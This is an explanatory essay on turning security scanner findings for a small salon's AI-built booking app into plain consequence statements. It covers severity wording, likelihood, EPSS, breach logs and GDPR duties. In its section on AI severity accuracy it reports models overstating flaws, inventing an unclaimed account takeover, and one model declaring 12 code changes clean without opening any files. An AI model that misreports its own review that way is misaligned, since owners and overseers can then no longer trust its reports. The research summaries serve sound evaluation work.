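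In the laboratory, 36 people aged 19 to 30 used their own phones, half with the ordinary screen and half with the new one. They made six choices, each between two apps that did the same job. One app always requested more permissions, and participants could choose neither.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 332 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Averaged over the six choices, the share who picked the app with more permissions fell from 47% with the ordinary screen to 32% with the examples. The share who picked the app with fewer permissions stayed at 46%, and the share who chose neither rose from 7% to 21%.

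On average, the examples put people off the riskier apps but not the safer ones, so people seemed better at telling the two apart. The results varied between pairs of apps. In one pair, the share of people choosing an app that requested no permissions rose from 49% to 68%, and the share choosing the other app fell from 45% to 23%. But in the pair of note-taking apps, the share choosing the one with only two permissions dropped from 79% to 58%, while the one with eight stayed at 13%. Many people rejected both note-taking apps, which looks more like general alarm. In the laboratory, where only 18 people saw each screen, the share choosing the apps with fewer permissions also fell, from 57% to 46%.

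The examples didn't scare people away from every app, though. The choice between two weather apps barely changed online. One participant explained, "The only permission it needed was my location. That makes sense." This participant had compared the data at risk with the app's purpose, and the salon owner needs to do the same with her findings.

It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the new wording, because the experiment didn't test it separately from the new screen's personal data, pictures and slightly larger headings. Participants also lost nothing by rejecting both apps, whereas an owner who takes her booking page offline loses customers.

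### Harm to oneself and harm to customers

The questions in the Texas surveys were about "your information" and "your computer". The salon owner has to judge harm to 1,200 other people, so she could rank the harms differently.

A website outage annoys a student, who can visit plenty of other sites, but the site's owner loses bookings, so she would probably rate finding C well above the students' 4.51. A leak of the customer table exposes other people's phone numbers and may cost her nothing that day. If she thinks mainly about her own losses, she could rank C above A, even though both descriptions are clear. She might also do the opposite, because she knows these customers and would have to tell all 1,200 of them about the leak. Neither survey varied whose data was at risk or how many people it concerned.

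The closest evidence on harm to others comes from Harbach's online experiment, in which participants helped a fictional friend, John, choose smartphone apps. When the new screen showed examples from John's data, the share of participants choosing the apps with more permissions fell by about 14 percentage points. This was similar to the 13-point drop in the laboratory, where people saw their own data.

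This suggests that people will act on a concrete threat to someone else's data. It doesn't prove that they care equally about both, because the two experiments differed in their participants and setting. John was also easy to care about because the participants saw a picture of him with his family, and protecting him took no money or effort. The salon owner may see her customers only as rows in a table, and she has to pay for the repair.

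Several of Harbach's laboratory participants said they had "nothing to hide" or were too uninteresting for anyone to attack. An owner who feels that way about her own phone number could easily assume her customers feel the same. But among 1,200 customers, one may well be hiding from a former partner, who would be able to find her from a list of her appointments.

### No direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have described the same findings to two groups of app owners, one with severity labels and the other with consequence statements, and checked which group's ranking was closer to an expert ranking. The Texas students never saw labels. Harbach compared concrete examples with a list of permissions, and neither screen showed severity ratings.

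The case for plain consequences therefore rests on comparing separate pieces of evidence. Students who read plain descriptions distinguished between harms much like the salon's leak and outage, so there is good reason to expect consequence statements to help the owner choose between A and C. There is less reason to expect them to help with a long list, because the students rated two-thirds of the 50 harms within a single point of each other.

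## How to write a consequence statement from a finding

The salon owner's scanner reported finding A as "High: row-level security disabled on table 'customers'". Somebody, either a person or an AI model, has to turn that into a sentence about her 1,200 customers. The writer needs facts that aren't in the scanner's message and has to leave out anything that nobody has checked. The steps, in order, are:

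1. Establish what somebody actually observed.
2. Name who could act: anyone on the internet, any logged-in user, or a colleague.
3. Name what that person could do: read, change, delete, spend or shut down.
4. Name whose data or money is at stake, and how many people it concerns.
5. State the precondition, if there is one.
6. State how sure the writer is.
7. End with the first thing the owner should do.

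Observation comes first because it limits what the writer can claim in the other steps.

### Confirmed and inferred findings

A writer can claim that "anyone on the internet can read your customers' emails" only after somebody has requested those emails without logging in and received them. A missing access rule in the code strongly suggests the flaw, but the live app may differ from the code, or something else may block the request.

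Bubble, another app builder, separates these cases in its security dashboard. According to Bubble's *Issue details*, the warning "Database exposure risks" appears only if Bubble's own check read sensitive data while logged out. "Missing privacy rules" appears if data that seems sensitive has no access rules, whether or not anyone has tried to read it. An owner who gets the exposure warning has a confirmed finding, while one who gets only the missing-rules warning has an inferred one.

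Trying the request also catches mistakes that reading the settings would miss. In an example from Bubble, an app's rule lets users see a task if it belongs to their company. A visitor who hasn't logged in has no company, so if a task has no company either, the two blanks match and the visitor can read it. A check for missing rules wouldn't catch this, because the rule exists.

Even a confirmed result can mislead, because Bubble's check may have read data that the owner meant everyone to see. Unless she marks her sensitive data herself, a prediction model decides what is sensitive. The check can also miss a real exposure, and that error is easier to overlook. If the test version of an app has an empty database, the check has nothing to read, so Bubble raises no exposure warning however bad the rules are.

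If the database is empty, the salon owner can test the finding by adding an invented customer, say "Test Person 4417", and having someone outside the app, such as a freelancer, request the customer table without logging in. If the invented name comes back, the finding is confirmed. She shouldn't rely on the builder's AI assistant for this test, since it may have her full access and could fetch the record even when a stranger couldn't. Opening the site in a private browser window isn't enough either, because the page may show a visitor nothing even if the database returns the records to anyone who requests them directly.

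Until somebody has run the test, the statement has to be more cautious:

> Your app's code appears to let anyone on the internet read your customers' names and phone numbers. Nobody has tested this yet. You can check this by adding a made-up customer and asking someone outside the app to request the customer table without logging in.

The owner should still do this today, since the test takes minutes and the possible loss is large.

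### Who could do what, and to whose data

Anyone can exploit finding A, but exploiting finding B, which lets a customer change other people's bookings, requires an account. Language models often misjudge what access an attacker needs. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had six models answer the CVSS questions for more than 31,000 catalogued flaws, using only the written descriptions. GPT-5, the best of them, was right about the access needed for 71.6% of the flaws, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 49.5%. The models tended to confuse "none" with "low", which at the salon would mean confusing everyone on the internet with everyone who has an account. Some of the errors occurred because the descriptions lacked the necessary context.

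A model may also fail to mention an attacker. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested AI models on code from their employer, Airbnb, that contained flaws the company had already confirmed. In one case, one model described a missing check as an unconventional coding approach, while another concluded that the same missing check let anyone trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in. The salon owner would probably ignore a remark about unconventional code, but not a warning that strangers could act in her customers' names.

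For the action, a plain verb is best. "Access" could mean reading or changing, and only a change can be undone from a backup.

Deciding how far to follow the consequences is harder. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a report about software that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. A recent AI model reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a new password and take over the account. The reporter had never claimed this, but the model included it and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers gave the model a version of the report that separated what the test had shown from what the reporter claimed, the score fell to 4.2. The two published scores for the flaw are 8.1 and 3.5, so the official raters also disagreed about where to stop.

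A writer can also stop too early, by describing only what the tester did. A tester who reads one invented record has shown that a stranger can read the table, so the statement should cover everyone in it. Feng and colleagues suggest describing the capability that an attacker has after exploiting the flaw. They discuss flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server. A careful tester may only make the server pause for ten seconds, but an attacker could do much more. For finding A, the capability is reading the customer table. Identity theft would take further steps that nobody has demonstrated, so it doesn't belong in the statement.

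Feng and colleagues designed a form to keep these things apart, with separate fields for the attacker's position, the preconditions, the capability gained, the effect observed in the test, the reporter's claims and the facts nobody has established. A writer could fill it in before writing the statement. The researchers tried the form on only four reports, and an AI model filled it in, so there is little evidence that it helps.

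The number of people affected should come from the same test if possible. Many databases can return a count of the rows a visitor may read, so the tester doesn't have to download 1,200 phone numbers to count them.

A precondition often fits into the opening words, as in "anyone who signs up for an account". The writer should make clear how hard the precondition is to meet, since a staff account is much harder to get than a customer account.

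The writer can show how certain a finding is by describing the test and giving its date. That certainty is separate from how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw, and a single "may" can't express both.

The statement should end with an instruction the owner can carry out herself, such as pasting this request into the builder: "Let customers see only their own record in the customer table." She can't carry out "Implement row-level security" herself. She should also have the test repeated after the repair, since Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs.

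### The five findings rewritten

The sound versions below assume that somebody has run the tests they mention.

| Finding | Weak | Overstated | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open customer table | Row-level security disabled on table "customers". | Hackers have stolen your customers' identities. | Anyone on the internet can read the names, phone numbers and appointments of your 1,200 customers without logging in. We confirmed this on 3 March by reading an invented record from outside the app. We don't know whether anyone else has read the table. First, ask your builder to let customers see only their own record. |
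| B: changeable bookings | Broken access control in bookings. | Anyone on the internet can take over your booking system. | Anyone who signs up for an account can change any of your customers' bookings. We confirmed this by using one test account to move another's booking. First, save a copy of your bookings so that you can restore them, then ask your builder to let customers change only their own. |
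| C: outage | No rate limiting. | Attackers can destroy your business whenever they like. | Someone who floods your site with requests may be able to stop online bookings until the flood ends. This wouldn't reveal your customers' details. The code sets no limit on requests, but we haven't tested this on your live site. First, ask your hosting company whether it blocks such floods. |
| D: missing header | X-Frame-Options header not set. | Criminals can hijack your customers' accounts and infect their phones. | Another website could show your booking page inside its own and trick a logged-in customer into clicking a button, such as "cancel booking". The attacker would first have to lure the customer to that website. We confirmed that the protective setting is missing, but haven't tested the trick. Ask your builder to add the setting the next time you change the app. |
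| E: build-only package | Critical vulnerability in a dependency. | Attackers can take full control of your website. | Your visitors can't reach this flaw. It is in a package that helps to build your app but isn't part of the live site. We checked the published files and the package isn't there. Ask your builder to update it the next time you change the app. |

The overstated version of B leaves out that the attacker needs an account, which makes the attack sound easier than it is. It also says the attacker can control the whole system, when the finding shows only that they can change bookings.

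Finding C will usually stay unconfirmed, because a successful test on the live site would cause an outage. The writer can still report what the code lacks, and the hosting company can say what protection it provides.

For finding D, the table assumes that the missing header is the one that stops other websites from displaying the salon's page inside their own. Bubble warns about this, and the warning's help page lists five dangers, including malware on users' devices and stolen login sessions. But the warning appears whenever the app's settings allow embedding, so it doesn't mean Bubble has observed any of these dangers in the owner's app. Bubble adds that allowing embedding isn't inherently harmful. An owner who read only the list of dangers might well rank D above A.

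A reassuring statement like E's also needs evidence. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible attack is enough for a high score, but a low score requires that no worse attack exists, which a report rarely establishes. The writer therefore has to check that the live app doesn't contain the package. Even then, the statement covers only flaws that an attacker triggers through the live site. Malicious code planted in the package could still do damage while the builder was assembling the app.

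### How often AI models get severity wrong

An AI model can write a fluent consequence statement for a flaw that is less serious than it thinks, or that doesn't exist.

Feng and colleagues asked eight models to rate the severity of 240 flaw reports from a programme that pays people for finding flaws. The software's makers and the people who reported the flaws had already agreed on the severity scores. The best result was 49.6% of reports labelled correctly, compared with 39.2% for answering "medium" every time. Every model overrated at least 45% of the reports under every phrasing of the request. When the request included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

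The researchers examined the models' reasoning on four of the reports and found that the models read "could lead to" as though the harm had already occurred, and often assumed the worst when a report left something out. Either error would produce overstated consequence statements. All eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind current models, so the percentages may be out of date. But the model that invented the account takeover, Claude Opus 5.5, came out in September 2026.

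A label can also contradict the score next to it. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), the label a model wrote matched the score it wrote in only 37.0% of cases when the model hadn't been trained for the task. Software can fix this by calculating the label from the score.

Specialised training seems to help. *VLAI* (2025) describes a classifier that predicted the later official label about 85% of the time. But it used flaw descriptions from public catalogues, so the result may not carry over to a flaw like the salon's.

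The largest recent set of checked findings comes from Anthropic, which used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. More than a third of the ratings were therefore too high, mostly because the flaw was real but less severe than rated. Agreement was higher in an earlier sample of 198 cases, where contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model about 90% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware.

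These are the company's own figures, and "real" covers more than an owner might expect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its true positive rate includes duplicates and flaws that nobody intends to fix. The security company VulnCheck doubts the rate and points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of five findings reported there, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a confirmed flaw. Five findings are too few to establish a rate, but 21,119 of the model's 23,019 candidates also had no outside review as of May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

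Tools that an app owner is more likely to use may produce more false findings. In Deng and colleagues' audits of AI-built apps, 44% of candidate flaws failed later checks. Every open-source model tested in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) flagged harmless code as vulnerable. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found high rates of false findings from AI-based detectors on real projects. Traditional scanners often gave many more warnings, most of them false.

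If 44% of the findings are false, then on average about four in ten vivid consequence statements will describe a harm that can't happen. An owner might safely ignore a vague warning about a false finding, but a vivid one could make her close the booking page and pay a developer to find that nothing was wrong. She might then disbelieve the next warning, which could be a real one about the customer table. No study here has measured this with app owners, but the risk is a good reason to write "can" only for findings that somebody has confirmed, and "appears to allow" for the rest.

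A scan that finds nothing isn't proof of safety either. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had three models search code that contained 49 known flaws, and the models found between 37% and 71% of them. When shown 40 code changes that had each introduced a flaw, the models found between 18% and 52% of the flaws. One model reported no problems in 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. So a consequence statement shouldn't turn "we found no problems" into "your customers' data is safe". The study measured only missed flaws, so it doesn't show how many of the models' other findings were false.

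### "Can be read" and "has been read"

The test with the invented customer shows that strangers can read the salon's customer table. To find out whether any of them have done so, somebody has to check the server's logs, which record the requests it received.

A log entry typically gives the time of a request, the network address it came from and what was requested. A request for every row from someone who hadn't logged in is suspicious, but an entry that merely mentions the customer table isn't, because the salon's own booking page requests customer records all day. The log may not show exactly what the server sent back, and a network address rarely identifies a person.

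Hosting services also delete logs after a while, sometimes within days. If the table has been open for six months and the logs cover only the past week, the owner can't use them to check the earlier months. A sound statement would be: "The logs for the past seven days show no request for the whole table. Older logs no longer exist, so we can't tell what happened before then." The owner should save the remaining logs as soon as she learns of the finding.

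If an outside researcher discovered the flaw by reading real records, at least one stranger has already read them, as at Moltbook.

In the European Union, the owner's legal duties depend on what happened. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An open table that nobody has accessed is a security failure, but it may not be a breach under this definition. Finding B could also lead to a breach, because altering someone's booking without permission counts as one.

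If there has been a breach, Article 33 requires the salon owner to notify the data protection authority without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of it where feasible. She doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but she must still keep a record of it. Article 34 requires her to tell the affected customers too if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, with some exceptions, such as when encryption made the data unreadable to the intruder.

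Names and phone numbers alone may not pose a high risk to most customers, but a list of appointments could endanger a customer who is hiding from a former partner.

Wrongly telling the owner "your customer data has been stolen" could lead her to report a breach that never happened and frighten 1,200 people. If she is told only of "potential data exposure", she may not realise that she should check the logs, and they may be gone by the time she does. If the logs don't show whether anyone read the table, she should ask the authority or a lawyer rather than assume that nobody did.

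Article 33 lets her supply information in phases, so she doesn't need every answer within 72 hours. The notification must describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records where possible, the likely consequences, and the measures she has taken or plans to take. A sound consequence statement would help her begin drafting most of this.

### Words that owners misread

Even common security terms can confuse people outside the field. In *"A five-year-old could understand it" versus "This is way too confusing"*, Neil, Healy and Haney (2025) interviewed 30 non-experts of different ages and education levels about definitions of cybersecurity and found that participants misinterpreted terms and concepts common in such definitions. A writer can't assume that an owner understands a word just because it appears in most security advice.

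Metaphors can be just as unclear. In Flinders University's *Understand 'phishing'?* (2026), Associate Professor Marsen explains that many security metaphors came from hacker culture and are often opaque to outsiders, although metaphors are commonly believed to help non-experts understand complex ideas. The salon owner could take "your app has a back door" to mean almost anything, but will understand "a stranger can read your customers' phone numbers."

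Simpler text doesn't always work better. *A Bridge Too Far* (Still, Still and Baruch, 2026) rewrote four official guides to everyday online security for people with weaker reading skills. The new versions had shorter sections, less jargon, concrete examples and relevant pictures, which lowered the average reading level from about eighth grade to sixth. The study then gave 106 university students either the original guides or the new ones, and tested their knowledge before and after.

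The new guides didn't improve the students' knowledge, and the students rated them slightly lower, at 4.3 out of 5 against 4.6 for the originals. Most students had little room to improve because they got nearly every question right beforehand. Among the 30 weaker readers, scores rose with the original guides and fell with the new ones. But only 15 of them had each version, and the group with the new guides had started with a higher score, so the fall may not mean much.

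Still and colleagues suggest that the simpler guides may not have looked like credible security advice. They mention an earlier experiment in which people thought a web browser was more secure after reading a description full of jargon. If app owners react the same way, a plain sentence about the customer table might seem less authoritative than "row-level security disabled". The students were reading general advice, though, not a report of a flaw in something they owned.

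The writer can keep the technical name by putting it on a separate line below the consequence statement. The owner can skip "row-level security disabled on table 'customers'", and the freelancer she hires will know what to look for. The technical name might also make the statement more credible, though Still and colleagues didn't test the two together.

Their writing guidelines are still a reasonable starting point. They recommend sentences of 10 to 15 words, one idea per paragraph and advice the reader can act on. The opening sentence of the sound version of A has 19 words, so a writer could split it: "Anyone on the internet can read your customer list without logging in. It holds the names, phone numbers and appointments of 1,200 people."

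## How to say how likely the harm is

An owner can't tell how likely a harm is from a sentence that says only what could happen. Suppose the salon's app also keeps a backup of the customer table at a web address with 40 random characters in it. "A stranger could download the details of your 1,200 customers" would be true of both the backup and finding A, the open customer table. But a stranger can read the table at any time, while he would need to get the backup's address before he could download it.

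A writer can deal with likelihood in five ways. Here they are for finding B, which lets one customer change another's bookings:

| Choice | What the owner reads |
|---|---|
| No likelihood | Someone could change your customers' bookings. |
| A word | Someone is unlikely to change your customers' bookings. |
| A number | There is a 4% chance that someone will change your customers' bookings in the next 30 days. |
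| A precondition | Anyone who signs up for an account can change your customers' bookings. |
| A grid | Likelihood: low. Impact: medium. (A tick marks the matching square.) |

### What people assume when nobody tells them

Without a stated likelihood, an owner may infer one from how bad the harm sounds. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment about a rise in sea level that was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". People put a higher number on those words when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected it, though the cliffs don't change how likely the rise is. Other researchers have found the same pattern in medical and forensic settings, and even with probabilities stated as numbers.

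One explanation is that people lean towards the higher figure because underestimating the chance of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it. The effect has limits, though, since students in Foster and colleagues' study rated every phishing harm as serious but not very likely. A frightening sentence won't necessarily make an owner think an attack is likely.

People who write warnings seem to do something similar. In two studies, Liefgreen and colleagues gave 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia descriptions of a possible impact and its chance of happening, such as 10–30%. The forecasters then clicked a square on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. They could mark an impact as severe without raising its likelihood, but overall they chose a higher likelihood for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated chance.

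In the main study, the effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. In the pilot, it appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In every country in both studies, forecasters who judged an impact to be more severe also tended to choose a higher likelihood.

The forecasters also translated warnings on the grid back into numbers, and again tended to give higher numbers when the impact was severe. An exaggeration could so grow at each step: a writer who finds a leak shocking might call it "likely" when the evidence supports only "possible", and the owner, equally shocked, might take "likely" to mean "almost certain". Nobody has tested this with security findings, but a sensible precaution is to write down the reasons for a likelihood before describing the harm.

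### When a severe storm is unlikely

People can also make the opposite mistake and worry too little when a warning calls the harm improbable. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, bases its yellow, amber and red warnings on both the likelihood of an event and its impact. An amber warning can mean that moderate damage is likely or that severe damage is possible but unlikely, and the public usually sees only the colour.

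Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, tested what happens when people see more. They showed wind warnings to 550 UK residents, half from Greater London and half from Yorkshire and the Humber, and randomly assigned each person to one of three formats. One group saw only the colour. Another also read a description of the likelihood and impact, and the last group got that text plus the Met Office's grid. Each person rated three warnings. These are the average ratings for concern, from 0 to 100:

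| Warning | Colour only | Text | Text and grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber: moderate impact, likely | 53.9 | 51.4 | 61.3 |
| Amber: severe impact, unlikely | 53.9 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Red: severe impact, likely | 70.7 | 71.2 | 72.7 |

The colour-only group saw a single amber warning, so its figure appears twice. That group also rated a yellow warning, which averaged 44.2.

Among people who had the extra information, the unlikely but severe storm caused the least concern, even though the Met Office gives it the same colour as the likely, moderate one. The gap between the two was small, at 5 points with text (roughly a fifth of a standard deviation) and 7 with the grid (roughly a third). In the text group, the red warning scored about 25 points higher than the unlikely storm, which is a full standard deviation.

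People's intentions followed the same order. Participants rated seven precautions, such as avoiding travel, from 1 ("would definitely not do this") to 5 ("would definitely do this"). In the text group, the average was 3.0 for the unlikely severe storm, 3.1 for the likely moderate one and 3.7 for the red warning. In the grid group, the averages were 3.2, 3.4 and 3.8. But intentions for the unlikely storm didn't differ significantly from the colour-only group's 3.2 for a plain amber warning. In the text group, then, calling the storm unlikely lowered concern but didn't reliably change what people planned to do.

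People who had just read that the unlikely storm could have severe impacts still expected less severe impacts from it than from the moderate one (52.3 against 55.7 with text). Some may have allowed for the low chance when they answered. Even so, an owner might likewise remember an "unlikely, severe" flaw as fairly mild.

The grid raised concern about both amber warnings but hardly changed concern about the red one, so the gap between the red warning and the likely, moderate amber one shrank from 20 points to 11. An owner who sees her findings on a grid might worry more about the mid-level ones without worrying any more about the most serious. Colours alone were also a problem, since 26% of the people who saw only colours were more concerned about yellow than about amber.

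Taylor and colleagues point out that being less concerned about an unlikely storm isn't necessarily a mistake, because people also lose out when they cancel a journey for nothing. But a storm passes within days, while the salon's backup stays online until somebody removes it. The owner can also eliminate the danger completely, which nobody can do with a storm. So a flaw that is unlikely to cause harm, but would be ruinous if it did, may be worth fixing this week even if she is right not to worry much about it.

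Taylor and colleagues suggest telling people which precautions make sense when a severe event is possible but unlikely. The precaution for the backup is to delete the file, which takes a few minutes.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Choosing a different phrase for the same low probability can also help. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared phrases such as "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants.

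In the first experiment, 301 UK residents each read one of four phrases about a flood and estimated its probability. The average estimates ranged only from 15% to 19%. The participants then chose a reason to complete the sentence. After "it is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91% picked a reason against a flood, such as the area being far from the river. The share was 86% for "the likelihood is low", 43% for "a small probability" and 21% for "there is a small possibility".

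People thought of reasons the flood wouldn't happen when it was described as "unlikely", but most thought of reasons it might when it was described as "a small possibility". A hair salon owner who reads that an attack is "unlikely" may likewise think of reasons nobody would attack a salon.

The word "unlikely" also affected how people judged the forecast itself. In another of the experiments, 414 people read newspaper headlines about future climate. They thought fewer scientists would agree with an "unlikely" forecast than with one that gave "a small possibility", and when the forecast was about rising temperatures, they also thought the evidence for it was weaker. An app owner could easily read "it is unlikely that anyone will download your backup" as doubt about whether the flaw exists, even if the flaw is certain and only the attack is improbable.

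The effect of wording on worry is less clear. When 802 people read four versions of a temperature forecast, their concern didn't differ between "unlikely", "a small probability", a numerical range and a version that presented the opposite outcome as likely. In a later experiment, positive wording such as "a small probability" did raise concern about temperature. Juanchich and colleagues also mention an earlier computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

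Here is the backup finding with that advice applied:

> Anyone who gets the address of your backup file can download the details of your 1,200 customers. The address is too long to guess, but there is a small chance it will leak, for example in a forwarded email. The first step is to delete the file or move it somewhere that requires a password.

The precondition in this version, "anyone who gets the address", is more useful to the owner than "small chance" because she can check it against what she knows. If she emailed the link to three stylists last month, she can judge the danger better than the writer can. "Small chance" is vague, and in the first experiment people's estimates for "unlikely" averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. However, none of these experiments compared preconditions with probability words, so the case for preconditions is based on reasoning,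 not a trial.

### EPSS, for flaws in public catalogues

For some flaws, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days. The score runs from 0 to 1 and changes daily. Koscinski and colleagues list some of its inputs, including the flaw's age, the vendor, mentions online and whether anyone has published code for an attack. EPSS uses machine learning to find the patterns that have preceded attacks.

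Each EPSS score belongs to an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of numbered flaws. Empirical Security, which trains the model, announced in *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) that version 5 covers more than 318,000 entries. When GitHub (2024) added EPSS to its list of flaws in packages, it also added a percentile, which is easy to confuse with the probability. An owner who reads "95th percentile" as "95% chance" could panic. In GitHub's example, a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means a 90.534% chance of exploitation within 30 days, which is higher than the chance for 95% of other flaws. Because most flaws have low scores, a flaw could rank above most others and still have only a 2% chance of exploitation.

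Even the EPSS probability is easy to misread. FIRST, which manages EPSS, describes it as the chance that someone will exploit the flaw "in the wild", meaning somewhere in the world. A score of 60% for a calendar package doesn't mean the salon has a 60% chance of a break-in.

"Exploit" also has a narrower meaning here than an owner would expect. According to CERT/CC (2022), a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, version 2 counted an attempted attack as an exploit only if a detection system recognised it on the network of a participating company's customer. Only about 10% of catalogued flaws had a detection pattern, and CERT/CC guessed that the networks belonged mostly to conventional mid-sized offices. Empirical Security reports that version 5 improved the underlying data, but the attacks on a small salon app may still differ from those on an office network.

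The 30-day period is short for a flaw that may stay open for a year. If the chance were 3% every month and each month were independent, the chance over 12 months would be:

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31, or 31%

Real scores move up and down, so this is only an illustration, but "3%" sounds negligible and "nearly one in three this year" doesn't.

Koscinski and colleagues looked back at flaws that CISA had listed as known to be exploited and found that fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% before they were listed. Accurate probabilities for rare events are seldom above 50%, so this doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong. But an owner can't assume that a flaw with a low score won't be exploited. Version 5 of the prediction model came out after that study. In Empirical Security's own test, it got 0.633 and version 4 got 0.514, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and perfect ranking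 gets 1.

The forecast adds little once attackers are known to be using a flaw. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*, a guide for security teams, recommends EPSS only when there is no other evidence of current exploitation.

EPSS has no score for finding A, because the missing access rule exists only in the salon's app and has no CVE number. CERT/CC gives misconfigurations as an example of flaws that never get one. CVE-2025-48757, which covers weak access rules on Lovable sites, is a partial exception, but a single score for that whole group couldn't show whether anyone will look at this salon's app. This leaves a large gap for app owners, since broken access control made up 339 (28.58%) of the 1,186 flaws that Deng and colleagues confirmed in AI-built apps.

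The catalogue also lacks some flaws in shared software. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 flaws that had a reserved CVE number and a public announcement but no catalogue entry. A missing EPSS score therefore means that nobody has estimated the probability, not that it is zero.

### Working out the likelihood for one app

Without a score, a writer can still reason about likelihood from how an attack would happen. Harm requires somebody to try the attack and the attack to work on this app, so:

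chance of harm = chance that somebody tries × chance that the attempt works

For finding A, the tester has already read the invented customer's data from outside, so the second part is close to 1 and only the first is in doubt. For finding E, the second part is zero for anyone attacking through the website, however many try, because the package never runs in the live app.

The likelihood of harm depends partly on who can reach the flaw, how much effort an attack takes, and whether a program can search for the flaw across many apps. The first two overlap with the CVSS questions about access and difficulty. The third resembles a question in SSVC, a decision system that produces instructions such as "Track" or "Act". SSVC users judge whether attackers could automate the early steps of an attack, from finding a target to exploiting the flaw.

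Being small doesn't protect an app from automated attacks. An attacker who picks targets by hand has little reason to choose a salon's app, but a program that tries every app it can find will try the salon's too.

Crissy Field and Red Access have shown that such searches are practical. Neither firm measured how often criminals run them, but the method is public and requires few resources, so it would be unwise to assume that criminals don't use it.

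| | A: open customer table | B: changeable bookings | E: build-only package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it? | Anyone on the internet | Anyone who signs up | No visitor |
| How much effort does it take? | Copy the key from the page and send one request | Create an account, find another booking's number and send an altered request | No amount of effort works through the live site |
| Can a program search many apps for it? | Yes, researchers have done so | With difficulty, because each app has its own sign-up and bookings | Yes, but the salon's live site has nothing for it to find |
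| Likelihood of harm | High enough to act today | Lower than A, but real | None through the website |

The answers for B depend on details that the owner can supply. If bookings have numbers such as 1001 and 1002, an attacker can guess the next one, but if each has a long random code, the attacker has to obtain it first. If the salon approves every new account by hand, "anyone who signs up" means only people the owner has let in, whereas an open sign-up form barely hinders an attacker.

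An attacker also has less to gain from B, because he can't sell a changed haircut appointment. The most likely attacker is a prankster or somebody with a grudge, and he would have to pick this particular salon. But a writer shouldn't rely too much on guesses about motive, because the owner may know of a bitter former employee the writer has never heard of.

How much attackers use a flaw isn't enough to decide its place in the list, as E shows. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks, argues that a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 that attackers aren't using is less dangerous in practice than one with a score of 6.5 that criminals are using for ransomware. That is a good reason to check EPSS for packages that run in the live app. But even an EPSS score of 90% for E would describe attacks on other people's websites.

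The writer can now add likelihood to each statement by giving the reasons for it:

- **A:** Anyone on the internet can read your customer list without logging in. It takes a few minutes, and a program can search thousands of apps for this mistake.
- **B:** Anyone who signs up for an account can change other customers' bookings. Sign-up is open to everyone, but an attacker would have to choose your salon and work out how its bookings are numbered.
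- **E:** Attackers may be using this flaw elsewhere, but they can't reach it through your website, because the package isn't part of the live site.

These versions don't need the word "likely", and the owner can tell when they go out of date. If she later closes public sign-up, she can see for herself that B has become harder to exploit.

### Percentages that nobody measured

An owner may still ask her AI assistant for a number, and it may well reply that there is an 85% chance of an attack. A useful test from CERT/CC's post is whether the phrase "the probability that" can be completed with a specific event and time period. An "85% risk" could mean the chance that someone finds the table, reads it or sells the data, either within a week or over the life of the app.

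Putting a number on the likelihood for finding A would also require someone to watch many apps with open customer tables for 30 days and count how many had those tables read by a stranger. The existing figures for AI-built apps measure how common flaws are, not how likely an attack is. Crissy Field found exposed email addresses in 21% of apps, and Deng and colleagues found flaws in 91%, but these percentages aren't the chances that someone will read the salon's table or attack an app.

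An assistant should leave out a percentage if it can't say what event the figure refers to, over what period, and what data it comes from. Replacing the percentage with "high" isn't much better unless the assistant also gives its reasons. An honest statement could be "We don't know how often attackers look for this, but anyone who looks will find it."

The owner can often decide without knowing the probability. Suppose a freelancer would charge €50 to repair finding A, and a leak would cost the salon €5,000 in lost customers and time. The repair pays for itself if the chance of a leak is above 50 ÷ 5,000, or 1%. Estimates of 5% and 85% both justify the repair, so she doesn't have to choose between them. Counting the harm to her 1,200 customers would lower the break-even point below 1%.

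## Whether people act when a warning states consequences

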